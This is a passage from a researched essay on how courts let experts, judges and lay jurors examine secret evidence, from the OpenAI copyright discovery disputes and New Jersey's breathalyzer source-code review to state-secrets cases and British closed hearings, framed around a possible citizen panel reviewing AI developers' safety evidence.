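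A more serious dispute concerns what the newspapers could have asked for. In July 2026 they asked the judge to penalise OpenAI, alleging that the company had told the court it had no tools to search its datasets and chat logs for their articles, although an employee later testified that it had run several such searches (CNA, *New York Times-led group asks court to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026), and in August it urged the judge to reject the request (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the public version of the employee's testimony is largely blacked out (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, 2026). Whatever the judge decides, an inspection can test only the material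 the company provides.

### Clients who want to see more

The newspapers wanted some of their own people, as well as their outside lawyers, to read confidential documents. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) let a party name up to five in-house lawyers to read attorneys'-eyes-only documents, provided those lawyers had no role in which they could use the documents for business or editorial decisions. Four named people at the Times, including its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, could read Microsoft's documents at that level, except those about licensing deals. The order also created a stricter tier for agreements with third parties, which the in-house lawyers could not read without permission. If an expert's report cited such an agreement, the in-house lawyers could read the report only with those parts blacked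 out.

The newspapers then wanted executives to see some of OpenAI's documents too. By July 2025 OpenAI had produced 26,971 documents and marked about 13,500 of them attorneys'-eyes-only. It proposed that the newspapers go through these and choose no more than 500 that they might show to named executives. In *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) replied that OpenAI had given no reason why the two sides should not sort the documents together, and sent both sides back to negotiate.

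A marking rate of one in two may be justified, since the lawsuit is about how OpenAI builds its products. But marking a document takes a company little effort, while anyone who objects must first read it. A citizen panel that accepted a developer's markings without question might find much of the file closed to it from the start.

OpenAI also resisted handing over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, even with identifying details removed. It wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations, which would have left the newspapers relying on their opponent's view of what was relevant. The newspapers complained that OpenAI was assuming "without justification" that they would break the protective order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*). Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and a district judge upheld her decision in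 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

### Which experts a company can keep out

The model order bars past and current employees of either side or of a competitor from serving as experts. In a field as small as frontier AI, that could exclude many of the people who understand the evidence, depending on who counts as a competitor.

OpenAI tried to stop the newspapers' expert, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, from seeing its training data because he was chief scientific officer of an AI company, Theodora AI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Moves to Protect Its IP in Copyright Suit Discovery Row* (2024)). In April 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang ruled that he could read OpenAI's confidential documents, because OpenAI had not shown that Theodora was a "meaningful competitor" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row*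 (2025)). Theodora is a small Chilean firm that works on bias in AI language. Wang called OpenAI's view of competition "wildly overbroad" because it would treat anyone working in AI as a competitor, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2025).

A California court, by contrast, denied an academic access to confidential material. Artists suing Stability AI and other developers wanted Dr. Zhao, who researches tools that disrupt AI models, to see the companies' source code and training data. The artists argued that he relied on research grants and did not compete for the companies' customers. According to the *Order re Dr. Zhao in Andersen v. Stability AI* (2025), the companies replied that his tools actively undermined their models. The magistrate judge denied him access, and the district judge let that decision stand in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, although Zhao may still testify without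 seeing the material.

The companies' worry is reasonable, because a researcher who reads a model's code may find better ways to attack it. But excluding researchers from a safety review for that reason would be damaging, since the people best able to find weaknesses in a model's safeguards are often those who regularly try to break them. If developers could veto these people, a panel would hear mainly from experts the developers did not consider a threat.

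### Defence lawyers who may not tell the accused

Criminal courts have adopted this arrangement for classified evidence. The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) requires a judge to issue a protective order when the government asks for one, and some of these orders forbid cleared defence lawyers to share classified material with their clients. Reagan cites the Moussaoui case and the prosecutions over the bombing of American embassies in East Africa as examples.

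A company loses little when it can't read a rival's price list, because its lawyers and accountants can analyse the list without the company's help. But a defendant may be the only person who can explain the evidence against him. Suppose a classified report places him at a meeting in Nairobi on 4 March, when he was in hospital in another city. His lawyer has read the report but isn't allowed to mention the meeting to him. She can ask him where he was all that spring and hope he mentions the hospital.

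The secrecy is easier to defend before trial than at trial, where the Abu Ali ruling forbids showing the jury classified evidence that the defendant has not seen.

### When someone breaks the order

Under the model order, a side that discloses protected material by mistake must tell the owner immediately, try to retrieve every copy and ask the people who received it to sign the undertaking. The court can punish deliberate or careless breaches as contempt.

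The best-known breach came in Apple's patent litigation with Samsung. Samsung's outside lawyers sent its staff an expert report without blacking out all the confidential terms of Apple's patent licences, including one with Nokia. The lawyers had every reason to obey the court order meant to keep those terms from Samsung's staff, but they made a redaction mistake. In 2014 a magistrate judge ordered the law firm to pay the legal costs that the breach had caused Apple and Nokia, about $2 million, but the payment could not undo the disclosure.

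One case is weak evidence of how often such leaks happen, and a client that gains from a leak has no reason to report it. But the case does suggest that redacted reports need a second check before the lawyers send them out. A citizen panel would rely on redacted reports even more than Samsung's staff did.

### Jurors who have signed nothing

All these precautions apply before trial. The model order does not list jurors among the people who may read the most sensitive documents, and it leaves the use of secrets at trial to "a separate agreement or order". It suggests that mock jurors, whom lawyers hire to rehearse a case, might sign a short undertaking before they see protected material, but it does not call for one from real jurors.

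A judge can warn real jurors not to discuss a trade secret, as in classified cases. Disclosure to the public gallery is a greater danger to the company, because the protective order stops covering information that lawfully enters the public record at trial. To prevent this, the company has to ask the judge to seal an exhibit or close part of the hearing. Even before trial, it must show that the specific material in a document qualifies for protection in order to file it under seal.

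Jurors often don't need to see the secret. In a copyright trial, an expert could testify that she found 40,000 of a newspaper's articles in a training dataset, and the other side's expert could dispute her count, without showing jurors the dataset. Jurors are more likely to need the original in a trade-secret case, where they may have to decide whether one engineer's design copies another's. As of early November 2026, the newspapers' case had not tested this, because the parties were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

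### A report the client cannot check

The arrangement's main weakness is that clients must act on advice without seeing the basis for it. An outside lawyer might advise a newspaper to accept a settlement because of what she read in OpenAI's files. The newspaper's executives can ask how confident she is, but she can't tell them which document changed her mind.

Clients in a lawsuit have some reason to trust an expert who sees files they cannot. They chose her and can replace her, and the other side also has experts who know the files. If the newspaper's expert exaggerates what she found, OpenAI's lawyers will attack her testimony. This check works less well if she overlooks something, because OpenAI has no reason to point out a document that would hurt it. The client might have recognised the document's importance at once, but never sees it.

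Members of a citizen panel would have less reason to trust the expert who read a developer's safety evidence for them, because they would not have chosen her and might not know enough to question her well. If the developer had approved her, they could reasonably wonder whom it had rejected. Courts can appoint an expert who serves the judge rather than either party. This addresses divided loyalty, but still leaves no one to check that expert's reading of the evidence.

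A panel could instead send in two readers with opposing views, one of them chosen by the developer's critics. Both would inspect the same files and write a joint statement of where they agreed and disagreed. Panel members could then concentrate on the disagreements, and each reader would have a chance to catch what the other missed. The terms of access would have to let the readers tell the panel something useful. Under the Microsoft protocol, even an inspector's notes about the data are attorneys'-eyes-only. Before inspecting the files, a panel's readers would need permission to report whether the developer's public summary left out a failed test, even if they could not describe the test.

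## Neutral experts who examine secret evidence for a court

Experts who read a company's files under a protective order usually work for one of the parties. A court can also appoint its own specialist to examine the secret and explain it to whoever decides the case. The argument for this is that lay people need help with technical evidence and can trust that help more if the expert owes nothing to either side. If one expert testifies that a program is sound and another that it is full of errors, a juror can't settle the matter by reading the code. According to FindLaw's *Assisting the Court*, the committee behind the federal rule on court-appointed experts worried that parties could "shop" for witnesses who would say what they wanted. A company may also be more willing to open its files to one outsider than to its opponent.

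### Court experts, special masters and technical advisers

American federal judges can appoint a neutral specialist under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, or a court's inherent power to do what its work requires, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency.

| | Court-appointed expert (Rule 706) | Special master (Rule 53) | Technical adviser (inherent power) |
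|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Gives evidence | Runs part of the case or recommends findings | Explains technical matters to the judge |
| Who chooses | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | The judge, after hearing the parties | The judge, sometimes without the parties |
| Who pays | Public funds in criminal cases, the parties in most civil ones | The parties, or a fund the court controls | No fixed rule |
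| Who may question them | Both sides, before and at trial | Nobody cross-examines them, but the parties can object to their report | Usually nobody |
| Does a jury hear them? | Yes, if someone calls them | Not normally | No |

Only the court-appointed expert is meant to speak to jurors. The judge may choose someone both sides accept or choose independently, under the U.S. Code's *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses*. The expert must share any findings with the parties, and each side can cross-examine the expert, even the side that called them. Both sides may still call their own experts. The judge may also tell jurors that the court appointed the expert, which the drafters thought "essential" if such experts were to be fully effective, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 706*. Tennessee is more cautious and does not let judges pick their own experts on questions for a jury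 unless some other law allows it, under Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706*.

A technical adviser is the hardest of the three to check. Some courts have not let the parties help choose the adviser or read the adviser's report, so an adviser could mislead a judge without either side finding out.

### The secret code in New Jersey's breath tests

New Jersey's highest court tried to arrange a neutral review of secret software in a dispute over the Alcotest 7110, a machine that police used to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more is guilty without further proof, so an error in the software could lead to a wrongful conviction. Twenty drivers challenged the machine, and the court appointed a retired appeals judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear the scientific evidence. He could have named independent experts but decided he didn't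 need any, partly because the proceedings were close to criminal ones, according to the copy of his report in *Alcotest Breath Machine*.

The manufacturer, Draeger, refused to disclose its source code and declined an invitation to join the case. King concluded that he could count this refusal against the machine, but he went ahead without the code, relying on tests in which the machine measured samples of known alcohol content. In February 2007 he found the machine generally reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the court ordered a review of the code.

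Under the original plan in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Chun* (2007), one independent software firm would do the work and report within 90 days. The drivers would propose a firm and pay for it. If Draeger objected, it would name another, and if the two sides still disagreed, King would choose. They could not agree, and King told the court that he was not well equipped to make the choice. The court then let each side pick and pay for its own firm. According to *Breathalyzer Source Code Revealed*, a post by Nonillion on the technology site Slashdot, Base One Technologies did the work for the drivers. Bruce Geller testified as Draeger's expert. The two sides' reports reached different conclusions, and King heard ten more days of testimony.

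Geller found the most serious defect, although Draeger was paying for his side's review. The machine measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). If the first two breaths give results too far apart, the driver blows a third time, which makes six readings. The programmer had set aside room for only four, so the machine could overlook the fuel cell's reading of the second breath.

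Suppose a driver's first breath reads far higher than the other two, which agree closely. The lowest reading from those two breaths is 0.079. The machine drops the third decimal place, in the driver's favour, so it should report 0.07. But if a programming mistake makes it skip 0.079, it uses the next lowest reading, 0.081, and reports 0.08, enough to put the driver at the legal limit. The court estimated that as many as five percent of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath, though the error would change the result for only some of them.

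Neither reviewer noticed that the program could raise the fuel cell's reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared one. The adjustment was meant to compensate for aging, which makes fuel cells react more slowly and read low. Draeger had promoted the two measurements as independent, but the adjustment meant that they were not entirely so. The court learned of it only because King had summoned Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code, who mentioned it near the end of his testimony.

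The reviewers also found that someone had switched off a feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. The drivers' expert said that the code contained thousands of mistakes. Draeger replied that most were matters of programming style.

### How the judges weighed the defects

King was impressed by Shaffer's candour and still thought the machine reliable, provided that the state made certain changes. In 2008 the Supreme Court largely agreed. It held that only the memory error could produce a wrong report. It considered the adjustment for ageing fuel cells scientifically sound, and it did not think the reviewers' failure to spot the adjustment suggested deeper problems, because the machine had measured known samples accurately.

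That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the tests with known samples had not exposed the memory error, which appears only when a driver gives a third breath. Accurate results in ordinary conditions are good evidence that a program usually works, but little evidence of how it behaves in rare conditions that nobody tested.

The court ordered prosecutors to recalculate every result based on three breaths, using a formula that Shaffer had devised and the court had corrected. The state also had to:

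- have the memory error fixed and the shutdown feature switched back on;
- recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year;
- give lawyers and the public specific notice of any change to the software.

Draeger had to offer training to defence lawyers and their experts. The parties asked the court to name an independent firm for future reviews, but the court declined at that stage.

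The software fix never went into general use. The state argued that the corrected version would make its database of test results unworkable, and in *State of New Jersey v. Jane H. Chun* in 2013, the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed it to keep the old version with the correction worksheets. A review of the code also could not catch every way the machine might fail. In *State v. Cassidy* in 2018, the same court considered another special master's finding that a calibration failure had undermined the reliability of results.

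### When nobody will pay

New Jersey later bought a newer model, the Alcotest 9510, and in 2023 the court appointed a judge to examine it. Colleen Cunningham, the driver whose case the court had chosen, asked the state to pay for her experts. She argued that her case would affect drivers across New Jersey and that she was the named party only by chance. The state replied that paying would create a conflict of interest, because it would have to decide which experts the defence hired and how many.

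Arguments over money took up much of the next two years. The court refused to make the state pay for the experts, and Cunningham withdrew her challenge. Some of the lawyers proposed that the court provide and fund the experts itself. The court called this and the other proposals not viable and dismissed the case in December 2025, according to New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025). Individual drivers can still challenge the machine, but each would face the same problem of paying alone for a thorough review that would benefit everyone.

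### The breast-implant panels

Judges used neutral experts on a larger scale in the 1990s litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women claimed that implants had made them ill, and the two sides' experts disagreed about the science. A 2001 Federal Judicial Center report describes two types of independent panel. In Oregon, a federal judge appointed technical advisers to help him decide which experts' evidence to admit. The judge coordinating federal cases from around the country appointed four scientists under Rule 706. They reported in 1998 that the available studies did not show that implants caused the immune system and connective tissue diseases at issue.

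One panel could inform many trials, which made the expense easier to justify than in Cunningham's case. The scientists also worked mainly from published research, so other scientists could read the same studies and point out any mistakes the panel made, which outsiders could not do with Draeger's code.

### Secret software that matches DNA

In later disputes over software, courts have sometimes settled for an expert who is independent of the company but not of the parties. Corey Pickett was charged with murder after a shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Some of the evidence came from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a person is to have contributed to a mixed or very small DNA sample. The prosecution's expert was Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company that makes the program. The defence wanted to see the source code before questioning him.

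The company offered to let the defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, inspect the code while its staff supervised and filmed him. He could take notes only by hand and would owe an automatic $1 million for any breach. Adams objected that he could not test the code properly without running it, or understand all of it without consulting biologists and statisticians. The trial judge refused to order anything more.

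The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the code of novel DNA software, along with its bug reports and design documents, under a protective order. A judge deciding such a request should consider whether it has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything else particular to the case. According to Criminal Legal News, the judges wanted penalties that would make the protective order effective, including suspension of a lawyer's licence and criminal contempt.

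The appeals court was persuaded partly by problems with two other programs. Reviewers found that one developed in New York did not work as intended, and courts' access to the code of the other, STRmix, exposed errors that had led to misleading results. STRmix (2021) responded that some of what outside groups had told the court about its software was incorrect. Errors in earlier code don't necessarily discredit a program permanently. In March 2025, a New Jersey trial judge refused to exclude evidence from later versions of STRmix (*State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Superior Court of New Jersey, 2025).

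Perlin argued that reading the code was unnecessary and hardly practical. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and he estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, a witness for TrueAllele argues for testing. He ran five publicly available programs on DNA data from a gun in another case. All five linked the gun to the defendant, but their match statistics ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a roughly ten-billion-fold difference that might matter a great deal to a juror weighing the DNA against an alibi.

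Tests can show how a program performs on a known range of samples. Reading the code can also reveal an error that those samples would never trigger, as in Chun. An expert working for the court could do both, but in Pickett's case the defence had to do that work.

### Why judges seldom appoint experts

A Federal Judicial Center survey of federal trial judges, published in 1993, found that only about one in five respondents had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, although most thought such experts could be helpful. Judges said they reserved the power for unusual cases and preferred to leave evidence to the parties. They also had trouble finding neutral specialists and arranging payment, and often learned too late that they needed an expert. King had similar difficulty choosing a software firm. The survey is old, and *Chapter 5 Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706* reports that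 appointments have since become more common in bankruptcy cases, but the chapter still describes federal courts as generally reluctant to make them.

The same research offers some evidence of deference to court-appointed experts. Judges who had appointed experts recalled that the outcome was nearly always consistent with the expert's view. Jurors and judges may have deferred to the expert, or the expert may usually have been right, with the other evidence pointing the same way. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give comparable jurors the same testimony and tell only some of them that the court had chosen the witness.

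### Does the expert become the real decider?

Jurors find it harder to avoid deferring to an expert when the evidence is secret. Suppose jurors have to decide whether a carmaker knew that its braking software could fail, and only the court's expert has read the code. If she says that any competent engineer would have seen the fault, the jurors may have no basis for disagreeing. Cross-examination helps much less if the lawyers haven't seen the code either.

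The lay body could limit her influence by putting its questions in writing before she starts. Jurors could ask how often the fault would occur and what warning the engineers had, instead of asking whether the carmaker was to blame. The expert would then supply the facts and leave the jurors to decide what they meant. Similarly, the reviewers in Chun could explain the memory error, but the court decided that prosecutors could correct the affected results instead of discarding them. Written questions work less well for problems nobody suspects. The drivers could not have asked about the fuel-cell adjustment, so a good list would also ask the expert to report anything important that the questions missed.

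Two experts with opposed views could check each other, but they cost more, and lay people may have to judge a technical argument they can't follow. Two experts can also miss the same problem, as both of Chun's reviewers did with the adjustment. The expert may need the power to question the people who wrote the program, as King did when he summoned Shaffer.

Published reasons let outsiders check at least part of the expert's work. The New Jersey court described the memory error and attached a correction worksheet, so a driver's lawyer could recalculate a result without seeing Draeger's code. The court could do this because explaining the mistake revealed little that a competitor could use. Publication is harder when the explanation itself is dangerous, which could happen if a citizen panel's expert found a way around an AI model's safeguards.

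## Taking the decision away from lay people

A neutral expert still has to share findings with the lay people who decide. Courts and governments sometimes consider even this too risky and give the decision to a judge or another professional.

One argument for taking the decision away from lay people is that some secrets are so dangerous that every extra reader matters. A jury of twelve with four alternates adds sixteen people who could repeat what they read. Even if each of them is as discreet as a judge, sixteen people are more likely than one to make a careless remark.

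The other argument is about fairness. Suppose a company says its missile guidance system met its contract terms, and the proof is in a secret log of nine failed tests. Jurors who get a summary learn only that some tests failed, while a judge who reads the log can see that a faulty cable at the test range caused all nine failures, so the company would get a fairer hearing from the judge. But this is true only if the judge reads the log, and in the leading American case on military secrets no judge read the disputed document.

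### Loral's lost jury

Loral designed and made classified equipment for the Air Force as a subcontractor of McDonnell Douglas. In 1973 it sued McDonnell Douglas over the subcontract and asked for a jury. The trial judge, Marvin Frankel, denied the request and sent the case to a magistrate, who would hear the evidence and propose findings. In *Loral Corporation v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1977), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let both orders stand.

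The Defense Department was willing to clear the judge, the magistrate, the lawyers and their staff. The government, which was not a party to the suit, objected to clearing jurors. The appeals court agreed that it was not feasible, for four reasons:

- investigating prospective jurors would cause long delays;
- jurors do not have the training and career incentives that help employees keep a long-term promise of secrecy;
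- it would be difficult to check over the years whether they had kept it;
- the investigations might have a "chilling effect" on how jurors did their job.

These are serious objections to vetting jurors, but they rule out a jury only if jurors need vetting. The court assumed they did. Four years later, the Chief Justice rejected that assumption in his first security procedures for criminal trials. Jurors in espionage cases have since read documents at least as sensitive as the confidential and secret papers in Loral's suit.

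The court also held that both companies had effectively waived a jury by promising in their contracts to protect classified material. That makes *Loral* weaker authority for excluding people who never signed such a contract. Keeping the case among professionals did not guarantee secrecy either, since the two sides were already arguing about whether classified papers had been exposed in the court clerk's office.

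### Halpern's closed trial

The same appeals court had earlier heard a case in which the person suing already knew the secret. In 1941 Otto Halpern discovered a way to hide an object from radar. He applied for a patent in 1945, and the Commissioner of Patents ordered him to keep the invention secret. Six years later the Patent Office told him that fourteen of his claims qualified for a patent, but that it could not issue one while the order lasted. Congress had promised compensation to inventors in this position. When the military departments refused to pay him, he sued, and the government argued that even a closed trial would endanger the secret.

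In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), the Second Circuit replied that Congress could not have meant to create a right that existed only at officials' mercy. It held that the trial judge could hear the case in a closed courtroom if this carried no serious risk of revealing military secrets. Halpern said the only witnesses would be people who knew all about the invention. The Second Circuit thought that a court reporter and other essential staff could get clearances, and that the Navy could, if necessary, lend the stenographers who already typed its letters about the invention.

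The judges allowed the case to continue by limiting it to people who already knew the secret or could get official permission to hear it. Randomly chosen jurors would fit neither group. The solution also depends on the government's cooperation. In *Clift v. United States*, a later suit by an inventor, the US District Court for the District of Connecticut suspended the exchange of evidence in December 1979 until the government could lawfully hand over the documents. More than eleven years later, the court was still waiting for what it called a "deus ex machina".

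### Secrets that no judge reads

The government relied partly on the state-secrets privilege in arguing against Halpern. This is its right to withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rules come from the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber had crashed in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The trial judge ordered the government to give him the report so he could check it for secrets. When officials refused, he treated the government's negligence as proved and awarded the widows damages.

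The Supreme Court reversed that judgment without reading the report. It held that the head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. A judge then decides whether the circumstances justify the claim. The judge should examine the claim more closely if the other side badly needs the evidence, but no amount of need can defeat a valid claim. The Court doubted the widows' need for the report, because the Air Force had offered to let them question the surviving crew and nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused the crash.

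The widows settled for 75 percent of the original award. In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men found out on the internet that the government had declassified its accident records, and she ordered the report. The families went back to court, arguing that the report had never contained anything sensitive and that officials had lied about it. They lost in *Herring v. United States* (2005), where the Third Circuit held that the Air Force's claim could reasonably be read as covering the workings of the bomber itself, and so was not a fraud on the court. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original ‘state secrets’ case papers not ‘fraud on court’* (2005) agrees with the families about the report's contents, saying that the papers reveal no military secrets.

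The 2005 ruling decided only whether officials had committed fraud, which is very hard to prove. It does not show that the report had to stay secret. If the trial judge had read the report in 1950, he could have formed his own view while the widows' claim was still open.

If a judge upholds the privilege, the case often continues without the evidence. But the judge will dismiss it if the person suing cannot prove the claim without the secret, or if the secret would have given the other side a valid defence. *The State Secrets Privilege and Other Limits on Litigation Involving Classified Information* (Liu, 2009) describes a job applicant who said that the FBI had rejected him because of his father's ties to socialist organisations. The FBI answered that it had a lawful but secret reason. The appeals judges examined the FBI's explanation in private, accepted it, and ended the suit. The applicant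 lost without learning the reason, but judges independent of the FBI had reviewed it.

### The stealth aircraft that nobody could sue over

In 1991 the Navy cancelled a $4.8 billion contract for a stealth aircraft that was almost two years late, and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The contractors blamed the government for not sharing what it already knew about building stealth aircraft. To help them argue this, the government gave ten members of the contractors' legal team access to secrets about two earlier planes.

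According to the US Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a former Navy official revealed military secrets that neither legal team had permission to know while answering questions from both sides. Copies of his testimony circulated widely, and court filings quoted it, until security officials noticed the breach a month later. Another witness interview led to further disclosures. The Air Force warned that even innocuous questions had become too risky. The trial court then stopped the inquiry into what the government had known, fearing that any ruling on the point would be "a sham" because the privilege hid so many potentially decisive facts.

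The Supreme Court decided unanimously that the government could not use the courts to recover the $1.35 billion, and that the contractors could not use them to collect the $1.2 billion a lower court had once awarded them. The justices thought it unfair to let the government pursue its claim while secrecy blocked the contractors' defence.

The case had no jury, because the court that hears such contract claims does not use one. The leaks happened even though professionals ran the entire case, several of them with special clearances. Replacing jurors with a judge would reduce the number of people who see the secret evidence, but lawyers and witnesses could still reveal a secret during questioning.

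### Why criminal charges are dropped instead

Frankel denied Loral a jury, but the Constitution gives people accused of serious crimes a right to one, and a judge cannot try them alone unless they agree. The Supreme Court said in *Reynolds* that it would be "unconscionable" for the government to prosecute someone and then withhold evidence that might help the defence. So if no substitute for the secret evidence is adequate, the government has to show the evidence to the jury or accept a penalty under CIPA, which can mean losing the case.

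Secrecy often hurts the person suing in a civil case, as it did the widows, who settled for less, while in a criminal case it hurts the government. A citizen panel would be in the widows' position unless a law put the agency at a disadvantage for keeping evidence secret, for instance by barring it from using an AI model until the panel had reported.

### Denmark's abandoned prosecutions

In 2023, Danish prosecutors dropped two of the country's most prominent secrecy cases, against Claus Hjort Frederiksen, a former defence minister, and Lars Findsen, a former head of military intelligence. They had charged both men with leaking state secrets about cooperation between Danish authorities and the US National Security Agency in tapping cables.

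Prosecutors brought Hjort Frederiksen's case before lay judges, members of the public who sit with a professional judge. His lawyer asked for a jury, which Danish law provides for "political offences", and prosecutors objected, according to the court record published by Danmarks Domstole, the Danish courts. On 27 October the Supreme Court granted the request. The news site DKNyt reported that it also refused to close the whole of either trial, because the public already knew the cooperation existed. The trial court could still have closed parts of the proceedings.

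Five days later prosecutors dropped both cases, along with a third against a former employee of the domestic security service. Military intelligence had told them that it no longer considered it safe to give the courts its highly classified material, according to DKNyt. Without that material, prosecutors could not expect convictions. Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman, Folketingets Ombudsmand, later recorded that they gave this as their legal ground for dropping the cases.

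The prosecutors' explanation was mostly about openness rather than distrust of a jury. According to The Conversation, they also complained that Findsen could take classified papers home without rules on how he stored them or who saw them. They had been willing to show the secrets to lay judges, who, like jurors, are not security professionals. The case is better read as showing that an agency that controls the evidence can end a prosecution if it dislikes the court's conditions.

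Some people who wanted the two men tried or cleared were dissatisfied when the charges were dropped. In questions recorded in Folketinget's *REU Alm.del* (2023), the member of parliament Steffen Larsen objected to the chief prosecutor's statement that people could now leak the country's most sensitive secrets without punishment. He argued that the statement implied the two men were guilty, although no court had convicted them.

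### British inquests without juries

In England and Wales, a coroner investigates violent and unexplained deaths at a hearing called an inquest. If the police may have caused the death, the coroner normally sits with a jury of seven to eleven people. In these cases the state often has secrets to protect, such as intercepted phone calls.

The law bars some of this material even from coroners. Guidance that the Chief Coroner issued in January 2019 sets out what they should do:

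1. A lawyer with a high-level security clearance reads the material and advises whether it is relevant.
2. If it is, the lawyer may write a summary for the coroner alone.
3. If a summary is impossible or inadequate, the coroner asks for a judge to take over the inquest. The judge may read everything.
4. If the judge agrees that the material must stay secret, the inquest has to proceed without it, because an inquest cannot hold closed hearings.
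5. If the judge cannot investigate the death properly without the material, he or she should consider asking the government to replace the inquest with a public inquiry.

An inquiry can take evidence in private, but it has no jury. The jury therefore loses its role only after the other options have failed.

In 2008 the government proposed letting a minister order an inquest to sit without a jury if secret evidence was involved, but dropped the plan after strong opposition. It tried again the next year and gave up again. Critics objected that a minister could remove the jury from an investigation into the government's own agents. Parliament did, however, allow an inquiry to replace an inquest, so the government can still achieve much the same result less directly.

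The Azelle Rodney case is an example. A police officer shot Rodney dead in a car in north London in April 2005. The coroner concluded that he could not hold a full inquest because the law on intercepted communications kept parts of the police evidence from him. In 2010 the government set up an inquiry under Sir Christopher Holland, a retired High Court judge. Holland reported in 2013 that the officer had no lawful justification for opening fire. Prosecutors then charged the officer with murder, and a jury acquitted him in 2015.

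### Closed hearings with special advocates

British civil courts can go further than inquests. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge may hear secret evidence in a closed session that excludes the public, the government's opponent and the opponent's lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the opponent's interests in that session. The advocate can argue that the evidence is unreliable or that the government should disclose more of it. But after reading the secret material, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the opponent without permission.

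Few English civil trials have juries, so these hearings mainly exclude the people who brought the case. Still, they come closest to the ideal of a professional who sees all the evidence. Supporters say leaving secret evidence out is worse, because the court may then reach the wrong result or be unable to try the case at all. Ministers cited claims by former Guantánamo detainees that the government settled in 2010, and said it could not have used secret evidence to defend itself.

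The weakness is that the judge hears the government's full account but only a guess at the other side's. The special advocate, like a cleared defence lawyer whose client may not see the file, cannot ask the one person who might be able to explain the evidence. Even a judge who sees the government's whole file may therefore have only a partial view of the facts.

### Public confidence and checks on the state

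Critics of excluding juries say that a jury matters most when the state is accused of wrongdoing, and that officials are most likely to plead secrecy in these cases. Jurors do not depend on the government for their careers, and nobody can punish them for a verdict. A family may also accept a jury's finding more readily than that of a judge appointed by a minister.

Defenders reply that judges can be just as independent, and Holland's finding against the police officer supports them. He also published detailed reasons, which jurors do not normally give. One inquiry can't show how judges usually behave, and Rodney's family waited eight years for its report. But the officer's later acquittal is a reason not to assume that juries are always harder on the state than judges.

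The case for giving the decision to a professional depends on what the professional is allowed to do. A judge who reads the evidence, hears someone argue against the government and publishes reasons may well do better than jurors with a thin summary. The outcome in *Reynolds* is much harder to defend, because the widows were denied the report and no judge read it.

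## Whether jurors, grand jurors and panel members keep secrets

In Loral's case, the Second Circuit doubted that jurors would keep a long-term promise of secrecy. Jurors' past behavior is some evidence of whether the court was right, but the best-documented breach comes from a grand jury, whose members promise much more secrecy than trial jurors do.

### What each of them promises

American trial jurors must not discuss a case while it is going on. After the verdict, they may usually tell anyone, including reporters, what they heard and how they reached their decision. Federal law forbids grand jurors from doing this (Haynes 1997, *Rocky Flats Grand-Jury Members Plan To Show Feds Tried to Obstruct Justice*). A judge can order trial jurors to stay silent about particular evidence, and the cautionary instruction in classified cases is meant to stop them from repeating what they read. The espionage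 laws apply to jurors as they do to everyone else.

In England and Wales, the Juries Act 1974 makes it a crime to reveal what jurors said or how they voted while deliberating. Parliament added this offence in 2015 to replace an older rule that treated such disclosures as contempt of court. It also created offences for jurors who research their case during the trial. Jurors may still discuss what happened in open court and report misconduct by other jurors to the authorities.

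Lay people also sit on some committees that read companies' secrets. NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, has lay members on the committees that appraise new drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts consumer and patient representatives on its advisory committees. Both kinds of committee may see unpublished data that manufacturers supply in confidence.

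| Who | What they must keep secret | For how long | What can happen if they tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial juror | The case while it lasts, then only what a judge orders | Until the verdict, or for as long as the order lasts | A judge can punish contempt |
| US federal grand juror | Anything that happened before the grand jury | Permanently, unless a court lifts the duty | A judge can punish contempt |
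| Juror in England and Wales | The jury's deliberations and votes | No time limit | Up to two years in prison, if the Attorney General agrees to a prosecution |
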